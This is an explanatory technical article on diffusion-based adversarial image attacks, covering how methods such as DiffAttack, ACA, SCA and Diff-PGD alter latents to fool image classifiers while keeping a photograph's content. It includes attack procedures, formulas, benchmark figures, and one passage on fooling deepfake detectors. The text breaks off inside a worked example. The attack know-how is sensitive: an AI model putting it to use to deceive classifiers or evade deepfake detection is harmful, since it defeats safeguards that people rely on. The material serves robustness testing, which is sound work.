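# How diffusion-based adversarial image attacks keep the original picture's content, and what it costs them

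## What a diffusion-based attack does and why the picture can change

An adversarial example is an image altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person would still label it correctly. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories. Researchers build sets of these images to test how easily a classifier fails.

A diffusion-based attack builds adversarial images with a diffusion model, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. The attack converts a photograph into the generator's internal code, changes the code until a classifier mislabels the result, and runs the generator to turn the code back into a picture. The new picture tends to look natural because the generator learned from millions of natural pictures. However, its content may differ from the original's, and much of the work on these attacks since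 2023 has tried to prevent that.

### From a limit per pixel to unrestricted attacks

The older attacks change pixels directly. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, which *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) gives as the standard example, is a single line:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and L is the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. The attack changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The cap on the largest change to any one value is called an L∞ limit, and L∞ is one of a family of size measures called Lp norms. The limit is used as a substitute for human judgement, on the assumption that people won't notice the change if no pixel value moves far.

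An image with a low L∞ change can still have grainy noise that is easy to see, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, which introduced an attack called DiffAttack. Such noise also tends to fit the peculiarities of one classifier, so it works less well on others. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, list defences against it: smoothing the image first can wipe out small changes, and adversarial training (teaching the classifier on attacked images) helps a great deal if the attacker keeps to the same norm. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, argue that defences built for norm-limited attacks seem more robust than they are, because they fail on attacks of a new kind.

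Unrestricted attacks have no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. Early ones altered one property of the image, such as its shapes, its textures, or the colour of a region like a wall, where many colours look plausible. Diffusion-based attacks can alter all of these at once. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker makes small changes to the half-noisy states inside the generator, and these change the image's content.

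### Surrogate, target and transfer

An attack needs the classifier's gradients to determine how to change an image, and computing them requires the classifier's weights. Testers often don't have the weights of the model they are testing, called the target model, so they usually compute the gradients on a different classifier, the surrogate model, and then try the finished image on the target. An attack is said to transfer when it succeeds against target models that weren't used to create the image.

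Transfer to other classifiers is always partial. When Chen and colleagues ran DiffAttack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, accuracy on ResNet-50 fell from 92.7% to 3.7%. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 24.4% on VGG-19, another convolutional network, and from 93.7% to 48.8% on ViT-B, a vision transformer with a quite different design. The choice of surrogate matters as much as the choice of target. Averaged over the other ten classifiers, DiffAttack left 39.2% accuracy with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 65.4% with Inception-v3 and 22.2% with ConvNeXt.

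An attack that hardly changes the picture can fail to transfer to other classifiers. In the same tests, PerC-AL, an unrestricted attack that hides its changes in small colour differences, cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 6.5% but left the other ten classifiers at 86.8%, close to their accuracy on unaltered images.

A tester who can at least send images to the target has another option. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, estimate the useful direction from the probabilities that the target returns, with no surrogate. With up to 720 queries per image they cut the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%, against 17.7% for the strongest transfer attack in their comparison. (Three of these papers have a lead author named Chen. The names of the attacks tell them apart.)

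Some papers report the target model's accuracy after an attack, and others report the attack success rate, which is the share of altered images that the model mislabels. The two figures add up to 100%. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists an average success rate of 10.6% for unattacked images, because the classifiers mislabel that many anyway. A success rate of 60% on such a set may therefore include images that the classifiers already got wrong before the attack.

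### Diffusion, latents and inversion

During training, a diffusion model receives images with known amounts of random noise added and learns to predict that noise. Once it does this well at every noise level, it can produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and subtracting the predicted noise a little at a time.

Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind it, argues that diffusion models working on pixels spend much of their capacity on details that nobody can see. An autoencoder therefore comes first: its encoder turns the image into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. All the noising and denoising takes place on latents. If z₀ is the clean latent, the latent at noise level t is

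$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise and ᾱ runs from nearly 1 (almost no noise) down towards 0 (almost nothing else).

Attacks mostly use a sampler called DDIM, whose steps involve no chance. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, give one denoising step as a single formula, which is easier to read in two parts. The network takes the noisy latent, the noise level and the text prompt, and predicts the noise e. Removing e and rescaling gives a guess ẑ at the clean latent:

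$$\hat z = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; e}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The step then puts predicted noise back, at the slightly lower level that belongs to step t−1:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\; e$$

Since nothing here is random, the same noisy latent always yields the same picture.

DDIM inversion runs the sampler backwards to find the noisy latent that regenerates a given photograph. An exact reversal from z_{t−1} to z_t needs the noise prediction at z_t, which is not yet known, so in practice one uses the prediction at z_{t−1} and assumes that the two are close. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found that they are not close in the first steps away from the clean image, and that the error persists even with 1,000 steps. They tested simpler models that run on pixels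 and take no prompt, so the size of the error may differ in Stable Diffusion, although inversion there uses the same approximation. The error is a problem for attacks that invert an image only a short way, because they use those first steps.

Stable Diffusion strengthens a prompt's effect by exaggerating the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt, which also magnifies small inversion errors. Before the attack, both 2023 papers correct for this by adjusting the embedding of the empty prompt (the numbers that represent "no text") until the generator reproduces the photograph well.

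### The attack, step by step

With these parts the common procedure is short. The settings are those of DiffAttack.

1. The encoder turns a 224×224 photograph into a latent.
2. DDIM inversion takes the latent part of the way towards noise. DiffAttack divides the whole path into 20 steps and goes back 5 of them. This distance is the inversion depth.
3. Five denoising steps, with the name of the correct class as the prompt, and then the decoder produce a picture. On the first pass it is nearly the original.
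4. The surrogate model classifies the picture, and the attack computes a loss from the answer.
5. The gradient of that loss passes back through the classifier, the decoder and all five denoising steps to the noisy latent, and an optimiser moves the latent a small distance.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, 30 times in all. The tester then tries the final picture on the target models.

The generator and the classifier stay as they are throughout. Only the noisy latent changes.

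Step 5 takes the most memory, since an ordinary gradient computation must store the intermediate results of every denoising step. In ACA (Adversarial Content Attack), from the other 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating the whole effect of denoising on the gradient as one constant. Pan and colleagues rebuild the intermediate results when they need them, which reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes in their tests and let them go back 20 steps out of 50. They believe memory limits kept earlier attacks from going back more than a few steps. If so, the short inversions in older papers partly reflect the limited memory of graphics cards at the time, as well as any concern for preserving the picture.

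DiffAttack and ACA started this line of work. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 outperform them but keep their basic structure. The 2026 query attack by Chen and colleagues still inverts an image over 5 of 20 steps, and it uses the same thousand ImageNet photographs and eleven classifiers as the DiffAttack paper. On those photographs, DiffAttack reduces the classifiers' average accuracy to 39.4%, and the stronger version of APA, the attack by Jiang and colleagues, reduces it to 17.7%.

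### What the attack optimises

The textbook problem is to find the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. That is hard to solve directly, so attackers have long replaced it with a sum of two quantities, distance from the original and classification loss, each with a weight. Diffusion-based attacks inherit this form:

$$\min_{z_t}\; -J(x', y) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, C_i(x', x)$$

J is the surrogate's loss on the altered picture x′. Each C is a content term, any added loss that keeps the result close to the original picture x, and each λ is its weight. The alternative is a latent bound, a hard limit κ on how far the altered latent may move:

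$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \kappa$$

where δ is the change to the noisy latent.

DiffAttack uses the weighted sum. Its content term, with weight 100, compares self-attention maps, which are tables inside the generator that reflect the layout of the image. The attack loss has weight 10, and a third term, meant to improve transfer, has weight 10,000. These weights are a poor guide to priorities because the three terms have different natural sizes. Pan and colleagues use a perceptual distance between the two pictures as their content term, with weight 2. ACA combines both forms, using a latent bound and a squared-error term with weight 0.1.

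A weighted term discourages changes to the picture but doesn't limit them. A larger change still improves the sum if it raises the classification loss enough, and that loss has no ceiling, so it can keep rising long after the surrogate's prediction has changed. Continuing past that point may help a transfer attack, since an image just past the surrogate's decision boundary may not be past the target's. The query attack uses the target's own output, so it can stop searching as soon as the label flips. A bound does limit changes, but it doesn't penalize any change within the limit, and a small bound on the latent can still allow a large change to the picture.

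Jiang and colleagues regard attack success and preserving the picture as directly conflicting goals. They warn that an optimiser given a weighted sum of the two will often damage the picture to raise attack success. They therefore separate the goals by first fine-tuning the generator on the photograph, so that it reproduces the photograph more reliably, and only then attacking.

### Why the picture changes

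Two measures, FID and LPIPS, recur in the evidence. FID measures the distance between two sets of images in a network's feature space, and LPIPS is a learned measure of the distance between an altered image and its original. Lower scores mean the images are more alike. The FID figures here compare the thousand test images with ImageNet's validation set, so even the unaltered images score 57.8.

Compressing a picture for the diffusion model changes it even without an attack. *Deep Compression Autoencoder for Efficient High-Resolution Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that encoding and decoding 256×256-pixel ImageNet pictures with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder gives an LPIPS of 0.063 and a pixel error that works out to roughly 14 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Pan and colleagues measured an LPIPS of about 0.13 to 0.14 for finished DiffAttack images. The image sizes differ, so the comparison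 is rough, but compression alone may account for a good part of the measured distance. Errors in the inversion add to it.

The latent is also much smaller than the image. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position, so the latent has 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136 values. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) gives the same ratio, 48 to 1, for 256×256 images. Each latent position corresponds to a patch of 8×8 pixels, as *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) explains for the autoencoder of Flux, a newer generator with the same factor of eight. Four numbers therefore represent 192 pixel values, and a slight shift in one of them can alter the whole patch. The change can also spread beyond the patch, because every denoising step lets positions across the image influence one another.

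This is also why the changes look natural. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters the latent without any diffusion steps and still produces smooth, coherent changes, whereas pixel attacks produce grain. Denoising smooths the changes further by moving the altered latent towards something that resembles a real photograph. But it doesn't favour the attacker's original photograph over other realistic ones, so the result could just as well show a different dog on a slightly different lawn.

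Jiang and colleagues show that a fully inverted latent gives back nearly the original image if it is left unchanged, but a small amount of noise in the latent, particularly adversarial noise, yields an image that no longer matches. Chen and colleagues report that DiffAttack's FID is 97.9 with ten inverted steps and no other control, and 62.3 with five steps, the self-attention loss and the repaired reconstruction.

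### Three aims that papers often merge

A paper's claim that an attack preserves content, or that its changes are imperceptible, can mean any of three things: people still give the image the same label, the image keeps the original's layout and objects, or a person who sees only the altered image finds no sign of tampering.

An image can easily have some of these properties without the others. Pixel noise doesn't change the correct label or the layout, but it can look like tampering. If the street behind a tow truck is replaced with a different street, the photograph keeps its correct label and may look untouched, but anyone comparing it with the original would see the difference at once.

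Most content terms help preserve the layout. Self-attention losses, squared error and LPIPS all compare the result with the original, but none measures whether a person would keep the label or suspect an edit. Not every attacker wants to preserve the layout closely. In the ACA paper, Chen and colleagues say an ideal attack should be free to change texture and colour as long as the meaning stays. That helps to explain a large gap in LPIPS in the results of Pan and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, ACA and DiffAttack transfer almost equally well (60.5% and 60.9% average success), but ACA's images have an LPIPS of 0.378 and DiffAttack's 0.137. ACA does much worse at preserving layout, but the larger distance alone doesn't mean that it fails by its own standard.

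Fazlija and colleagues found the field's use of "unrestricted adversarial example" loose enough to need a formal definition. They start from an image x with exactly one correct label, which the classifier f gets right, and a transformation that no Lp limit on the pixels describes. The transformed image x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if three conditions hold:

$$h(x') = h(x)$$

$$f(x') \ne h(x')$$

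$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\right| \le \Delta$$

Here h is the label that human annotators most often give. The first line requires that label to stay the same, and the second requires the classifier to disagree with it. R_H is a human rating of how modified an image looks. The average rating of altered images may differ from that of unaltered ones by at most Δ, which is 0.2 in the paper's own study.

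The opening assumption excludes images that the classifier already got wrong, which account for the 10.6% "success" on untouched pictures. Attacks that bound the latent still qualify, because limiting the latent doesn't limit the pixels. To look unmodified, an altered picture only has to resemble others in its source collection, so an altered ImageNet picture may be as blurry and badly lit as other ImageNet pictures. The third condition concerns averages, so it suits a set of images better than a single one. A set can pass even if one of its images looks obviously altered.

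The definition covers the label and the signs of tampering but not the layout, so the tow truck on the wrong street would qualify. That is acceptable for a tester who only wants to reuse the original labels, but one who wants to know how a classifier handles small changes to a particular photograph has to check the layout separately.

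## Choosing what to alter and how much noise to start from

Before adding any content term, an attacker limits how much the picture can change by choosing how far to invert it towards noise and which of the generator's inputs to alter. In DiffAttack's ablation, inversion depth affected FID far more than the other two controls combined.

### Inversion depth

A diffusion model builds a picture from coarse to fine. The early denoising steps, which start from almost pure noise, fix the layout, such as where the horizon lies and how large a dog is. The late steps fill in fur, grain and edges. If an attack inverts a photograph only a short way, it alters a latent whose layout is already settled, and the few remaining steps can change little except detail. Inverting the photograph most of the way leaves the layout open, which gives the attack much more room to change the picture but means it may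 redraw the scene.

In the formula for a noisy latent, the clean latent has weight √ᾱ. With Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, that weight is about 0.8 a quarter of the way to pure noise, 0.5 halfway and 0.07 at the end. In the ACA paper, Chen and colleagues rearrange the formula to estimate how much a change to the noisy latent changes the clean one, and get a factor of 1/√ᾱ. The same small change is therefore multiplied by about 1.2 if made a quarter of the way to pure noise, 1.9 if made halfway and 14.6 if made at the end. These factors are only a rough guide, because the estimate treats the predicted noise as fixed, whereas the real network's prediction changes with the altered latent at every step.

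DiffAttack goes back 5 of 20 steps, a quarter of the path. In the ablation, Chen and colleagues found that going back five steps instead of ten, with no other control, cut the FID from 97.9 to 66.7. This removed 31 of the 40 points that separated the ten-step pictures from unaltered ones. Adding the self-attention loss and a better reconstruction together lowered the FID by another 4.4 points.

FID compares the whole set of pictures with other ImageNet photographs, so it doesn't measure whether each picture kept its original content. A score of 97.9 means the deep inversions produced damaged or odd-looking pictures. A natural-looking picture of a different street would hardly raise the score, so the ablation may understate how much of the original content the deeper setting lost.

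The ablation doesn't include success rates, so it doesn't show how much the shallower setting weakens the attack. The closest evidence is a separate test with VGG-19 as the surrogate, in which Chen and colleagues removed all of DiffAttack's structure controls. The average accuracy of the other classifiers fell from 38.2% to 25.5%, and FID rose from 63.9 to 96.2. The higher FID is so close to the ten-step figure that the test probably went back to ten steps as well. Accuracy on VGG-19 itself barely changed (2.7% with the controls, 3.9% without), so removing them helped only against classifiers that the attack hadn't used.

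How much noise an attack starts from depends on the number of inversion steps relative to the length of the sampler. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping five inversion steps while shortening the sampler from 20 steps to 10, which puts the starting point halfway to noise. They left the results out of their plots because the image quality was poor and the structure had changed completely.

In *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) start from little noise, altering the latent at the first or second of 20 steps. They attack deepfake detectors, which classify images as real or synthetic. Every image they altered using ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled a DenseNet-121 detector. The average structural similarity to the original (SSIM, where 1 means identical) was 0.78. A pixel attack with about the same SSIM succeeded 15%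 of the time.

So a shallow inversion can be enough, at least for this task. A detector has only two labels, and it probably relies on fine traces, which the last denoising steps rewrite. Pei and colleagues also don't report how often the detector fails on images that have gone through the generator without an adversarial change, and such failures may account for some of the 100%. Making an ImageNet classifier mistake a tow truck for something else probably requires a larger change.

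### Altering the latent or the prompt

Users usually edit images with Stable Diffusion by changing the text prompt. An attack could similarly adjust the prompt's embedding until the classifier misclassifies the image.

Chen and colleagues tried this for DiffAttack, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. They took the surrogate's two most likely classes for the photograph and reconstructed it with the first class name as the prompt. They then switched the prompt to the second class name and optimised its embedding until the surrogate predicted that class.

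| | Unaltered images | Prompt altered | Latent altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Inception-v3 | 80.5% | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| Average accuracy of the other ten classifiers | 89.4% | 80.1% | 65.4% |
| FID | 57.8 | 58.8 | 62.3 |

Both versions fool the surrogate equally well. The prompt version keeps the pictures almost as natural as the originals, with an FID one point higher, but it lowers the other classifiers' accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 24 for the latent version.

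Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a prompt embedding carries general meaning and acts on the whole picture at once, so it gives realistic results but little control over any particular area. A latent has separate numbers for each patch, and the attack can push many patches in a harmful direction together. The inversion depth probably adds to the difference, because with five steps left, most of what a prompt could influence is already in place. The prompt can then shift the picture only slightly, which takes it just over Inception-v3's decision boundary but often not over those of other classifiers.

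The comparison is not quite even, though, because the prompt version aims at one particular wrong class and lacks the loss that DiffAttack adds for transfer. In the paper's other tests, removing the transfer loss from the latent attack raised the remaining accuracy from 65.4% to 66.5%, while aiming the attack at the second most likely class raised it from 65.4% to 70.4%. If the two effects simply add up, they explain about 6 of the 15 points between the versions, and the choice of input explains the rest.

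Others also leave the prompt alone, for different reasons. In ACA, the prompt embedding holds the picture's meaning and the empty-prompt embedding holds the quality of the reconstruction, so Chen and colleagues alter neither. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, add that text consists of separate words, which makes it hard to find smooth and varied changes by following a gradient. (SCA stands for Semantic-Consistent Unrestricted Adversarial Attack. IDATA's lead author is also named Pan, so the attack names matter here too.)

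### Inversion error and null-text optimisation

An attack can only preserve a photograph that the generator reproduces properly to begin with. Strengthening the prompt magnifies DDIM's inversion errors, and the formula for it shows how much. The sampler combines the noise predicted with the prompt (e_C) and the noise predicted with an empty prompt (e_∅):

$$\tilde e = w\, e_C + (1-w)\, e_\varnothing$$

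The guidance scale w is 7.5 by default, so the sampler uses 7.5 times the first prediction minus 6.5 times the second. This multiplies any error in the gap between them by 7.5, and *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that this also spoils ordinary image edits. Running the inversion at 7.5 doesn't help, because according to the ACA paper it makes the noise less like the Gaussian noise the generator is designed to start from and leaves visible artefacts.

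DiffAttack and ACA both make this repair by adjusting the empty prompt's embedding, a technique from image editing called null-text optimisation.

1. Invert the photograph with w = 1, where the empty-prompt term drops out, and store every latent on the way: z*₀, z*₁ and so on up to z*_T.
2. Start denoising from z*_T with w = 7.5.
3. Before each step, adjust the empty-prompt embedding ∅_t so that the step lands as close as possible to the stored latent:

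$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\; \left\| z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, t, C, \varnothing_t) \right\|_2^2$$

4. Take the step, and continue from the latent that it actually reached (z̄), so that the next embedding can correct what this one missed.

The result is a noisy latent plus one tuned embedding for each step, and together they reproduce the photograph closely.

*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) needs less computation. It argues that the best empty-prompt embedding is close to the prompt embedding, so one can use the prompt embedding for both predictions. Both predictions then equal e_C, and the sum is w·e_C + (1 − w)·e_C = e_C, whatever w is. Guidance therefore has no effect, and the denoising path follows the inversion path, apart from the ordinary inversion error. Pei and colleagues get the same effect by setting w = 1.

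None of these repairs limits the attack. The embeddings are tuned to the denoising path of the unaltered photograph, and denoising leaves that path once the attack changes the latent. In DiffAttack, the optimised embeddings had a small measured benefit, lowering FID from 63.5 to 62.3 when added last. DiffAttack has less to repair than ACA because it inverts only five steps and uses a lower guidance scale of 2.5.

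### SCA's inversion

SCA goes back to the noisiest latent, as ACA does, but it finds the path in another way. It uses a sampler that adds fresh random noise at every step. With n_t for that noise, σ_t for its strength and μ for the network's prediction of the next latent, one step is

$$z_{t-1} = \mu(z_t) + \sigma_t\, n_t$$

In normal use n_t is random. SCA chooses it so that the sampler reproduces the photograph. It first makes a noisy copy of the clean latent for every noise level, each with its own independent noise. Then it works out which n_t would lead from each copy to the next:

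$$n_t = \frac{z_{t-1} - \mu(z_t)}{\sigma_t}$$

Whatever the network gets wrong in μ, the stored n_t makes up for it, so the unaltered latent gives back the encoded image exactly. (In the full method μ depends on two neighbouring latents, which lets the sampler finish in 10 to 20 steps.)

During the attack, SCA changes only the starting latent and replays the stored noise. Pan and colleagues explain that noise maps made this way have a higher variance than ordinary ones and carry a stronger imprint of the photograph. Every step therefore adds some of the original back, even after the attack has changed the starting latent. DDIM has no equivalent, because apart from the prompt and the tuned embeddings, all its information about the photograph is in the one latent that the attack alters. SCA caps the change to the latent, but its loss has no content term.

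On the usual thousand ImageNet photographs, SCA's images had an LPIPS of 0.136, against 0.597 for ACA. The ACA figure is uncertain, since the IDATA paper reported 0.378 for the same attack, but SCA's is well below both. SCA also took only 9.9 seconds per image, against 125 for ACA.

SCA's advantage over ACA in attack success comes from how the averages were calculated. The SCA paper lists averages three to four points above ACA's for each of four surrogates, but SCA's averages include the surrogate, where success is around 90%, and ACA's leave it out. Without the surrogate, SCA leads by at most 0.6 points (57.5% against 56.9%), and ACA is slightly ahead when ResNet-50 is the surrogate. SCA therefore transfers about as well as ACA while changing the picture much less. However, its results are close to those of DiffAttack, which has an LPIPS of 0.137 and also transfers about as well as ACA.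 A better inversion from full depth and a plain inversion from a quarter of the depth seem to give similar results, though none of these papers compares the two directly.

SCA also depends on its captions. Pan and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a coffee cup. With a short caption ("a coffee cup with a heart-shaped design in the foam"), the scene changed noticeably. With a longer one that also mentioned the saucer, the spoon and the floral tablecloth, it stayed close to the original. With no caption, the picture hardly changed and the attack failed. They suspect the constraint was too strong there. Another possible reason is that guidance has nothing to amplify without a prompt.

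The new inversion needs a new way to estimate gradients as well. ACA's shortcut of treating the whole denoising process as a constant gave SCA an average success of only 30.7% with ViT-B as surrogate. Pan and colleagues instead nudge the latent in random directions, observe how the output changes and combine the results, which gave 63.2%. (Both averages include the surrogate.)

### Diff-PGD's noise level

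Diff-PGD has the same control although it alters pixels. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, start from projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-line pixel attack many times and clips the total change to a limit. They insert a diffusion model between the picture and the classifier. In each round, the attack adds noise up to level K, denoises the result, and passes this cleaned picture to the classifier:

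$$x^{(i+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\!\left[\,x^{(i)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{denoise}(x^{(i)}, K)),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here f is the classifier, η is the step size and ε is the pixel limit, which is 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 in the main tests. Grain that the denoising removes can't raise the loss, so the attack has to find changes that survive denoising. The method produces both an altered picture that stays within the pixel limit and a denoised version of it that looks more natural but may exceed the limit.

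A larger K lets the diffusion model redraw more of the picture, so less of the original remains. Xue and colleagues recommend 10% to 30% of the full path, but their main experiments use 3 steps of 50, or 6%. For printed patches and images in a borrowed style, they use 2 steps of 10. Memory also limits K, because three steps took about 20 gigabytes. The same shortcut that ACA uses reduced that to 4 gigabytes, and the attack still fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images.

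Diff-PGD adds random noise, while DiffAttack uses DDIM inversion. *MDP* (2023), a paper on text-guided editing, points out that adding random noise can't guarantee a faithful reconstruction, which DDIM inversion is at least designed to produce. At the same depth, such as a quarter of the path, Diff-PGD is therefore likely to lose more detail than DiffAttack.

The denoising helps the attack against some defences. When Xue and colleagues placed a diffusion-based cleaning step in front of ResNet-50, Diff-PGD's cleaned pictures still succeeded 72% of the time, against 35% for plain PGD. The 87 people they surveyed also picked them as realistic more often than PGD's pictures. But the paper has no table that varies K and reports both success and similarity, so its recommended range for K is based mostly on experience.

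### How a wrong depth shows in the picture

The published settings cover nearly the whole range.

| Attack | Steps back | Share of the path | How it finds the noisy starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | 1 or 2 of 20 | 5–10% | DDIM inversion |
| Diff-PGD, main tests | 3 of 50 | 6% | Random noise |
| DiffAttack | 5 of 20 | 25% | DDIM inversion, tuned embeddings |
| IDATA | 20 of 50 | 40% | DDIM inversion |
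| ACA | All | 100% | DDIM inversion, tuned embeddings |
| SCA | All of 10–20 | 100% | Stored noise for each step |

These shares of the noising path aren't strictly comparable, because Diff-PGD uses a different diffusion model and the noise doesn't grow evenly along the path. IDATA can start as far along the path as it does because it controls the change to the image by other means.

When the inversion is too deep for its controls, things in the picture move, merge or vanish. The SCA paper shows an ACA image made from a photograph of a woman on a sled with a man beside her, in which the woman is missing. In another ACA image, a coffee cup is still recognizable, but its shape and surroundings are different. SCA's version changes only the lettering and the pattern in the foam. Small lettering is useful to check because it can change while the rest of the scene stays the same.

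An inversion that is too shallow is harder to spot because the picture looks fine. It shows up as poor transfer, meaning that the target models still classify the picture correctly even if the surrogate doesn't. The prompt-based version of DiffAttack also transfers poorly at the normal depth, so poor transfer alone doesn't prove that the inversion was too shallow.

Inversion error can also be mistaken for a badly chosen starting noise level. A tester can tell the two apart by reconstructing the image from the inverted latent before altering it. If the reconstruction already differs from the photograph, it needs to be fixed first, because a smaller attack won't restore the missing detail.

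The right depth also varies between photographs. Chen and colleagues mention in an appendix that they weaken the inversion for images that DiffAttack distorts too much. This is sensible for building a test set, but a single stated depth may then not describe every image in it. Anyone judging a published set needs to know which images got a weaker inversion, because the attack had the least freedom to change those images.

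## Holding the layout with self-attention maps

Inversion depth limits every kind of change to the picture. A content term can be more selective, because it compares one property of the altered picture with that of the original. DiffAttack compares self-attention maps, the tables inside the generator that show how strongly each image position draws on every other. Keeping these maps close to the originals should hold objects in place while leaving the attack some freedom to change colour and texture.

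### How the generator computes the map

Inside Stable Diffusion's denoising network, the noisy latent becomes a grid of features, with one list of numbers per position. A self-attention layer multiplies each position's features by two learned matrices, which gives the position a query and a key. It then takes the dot product of every query with every key, so each pair of positions gets a score, and turns the scores into weights:

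$$S = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Q contains the queries, K contains the keys, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. Dot products tend to grow with d, and dividing by √d corrects for that. The softmax makes the weights in each row positive numbers that add up to 1. Row i therefore shows how position i divides its attention among all positions, including itself. With two positions, scores of 2.2 and 0 give weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because e^2.2 is about 9 and e^0 is 1.

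Finally, the layer uses the weights to mix a third set of vectors, the values, which hold the information each position passes on to the others. The map is the table of weights and does not include the values. A 28×28 grid has 784 positions, so its map has 784 × 784 = 614,656 entries.

Cross-attention uses the same formula, except that the keys come from the words of the prompt. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture of bananas and a pineapple. The cross-attention map for "pineapple" is strong where the pineapple is, while the self-attention maps show the structure of the whole picture.

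### Why the map follows layout more than colour

The idea is older than diffusion models. In the DiffAttack preprint, Chen and colleagues trace it to Shechtman and Irani (2007) and Tumanyan and colleagues (2022), who found that descriptions based on self-similarity capture an image's structure and ignore its appearance. Such a description records which parts of a picture resemble one another, but not what they look like. In a photograph of a red car on a grey road, each patch of the car resembles the rest of the car more than it resembles the road, and that would still be true if the car were blue.

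Part of the reason is that the softmax depends only on the differences between scores in a row. Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 7.2 and 5, and the weights are still 0.9 and 0.1. If a recolouring added the same vector to every key, each row of scores would shift by a constant and the map wouldn't change. Real recolourings also change the queries, and the softmax doesn't generally cancel the effect of that. The map is therefore only roughly independent of colour, and painting half of a plain wall green would alter it.

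Experiments also suggest that self-attention carries layout. *Structure Disruption* (2025) describes a way to protect photographs against inpainting, in which a generator replaces part of a picture. The method disturbs the queries of the self-attention layers during the first denoising steps, and the generator then fails to produce a coherent image. However, DiffAttack runs only the last quarter of the denoising steps, so this evidence concerns a stage of generation that DiffAttack skips.

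*Attention Distillation*, a paper on image stylisation, uses self-attention features from a diffusion model to copy the style of a reference picture onto a new one, so self-attention must hold more than layout. The values probably carry much of the appearance, and DiffAttack's loss doesn't compare values. The claim that self-attention preserves layout is therefore safest when it refers only to the map.

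### DiffAttack's loss

DiffAttack keeps a fixed copy of the inverted latent. In each of its 30 rounds it denoises the copy and the altered latent side by side, and compares their self-attention maps at every step:

$$L_{\text{structure}} = \sum_t \left\| S_t - S_t^{\text{fix}} \right\|_2^2$$

S_t is the self-attention map from the altered latent at step t, and S_t^fix is the map from the copy. DiffAttack penalizes the difference between the two maps but doesn't replace one with the other. Image editors sometimes do replace them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of replacing self-attention and cross-attention maps at different denoising steps.

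The copy represents the generator's reconstruction of the photograph rather than the photograph itself, so the loss can't restore details that the inversion removed.

The formula in the paper adds up the squared differences, but DiffAttack's released code averages them within each map, then adds the averages over all layers and steps. It uses all 16 of Stable Diffusion's self-attention layers, which for a 224-pixel picture work on grids from 28×28 positions down to 4×4, so the five steps contribute 80 averages. All of them come from the noise prediction made with the prompt, not the one made with the empty prompt.

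Averaging gives coarse maps more influence on the loss. The largest possible squared distance for one row is 2, which happens when all its weight moves from one position to another. If every row of a 28×28 map changed that much, the average would be 2/784, or about 0.0026. For a 4×4 map it would be 2/16 = 0.125, 49 times as much. Each position on the 4×4 grid covers a block of about 56×56 pixels, so the loss penalizes rearranging large areas most.

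The squared distance also stays small when attention is spread thinly, even if all of it moves. Suppose a row divides its weight evenly among 100 positions, and an alteration shifts that weight to 100 different ones. The squared distance is then 200 × 0.01² = 0.02, a hundredth of the maximum.

### A worked example

Take a picture with two positions, a dog and a lawn. In the original, the dog's row is (0.9, 0.1) and the lawn's row is (0.2, 0.8). An alteration changes the dog's row to (0.7, 0.3) and leaves the lawn's as it was. The dog now draws more on the lawn, as it might if its outline had started to blur into the grass. The summed squared distance is

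$$(0.7-0.9)^2 + (0.3-0.1)^2 = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$$

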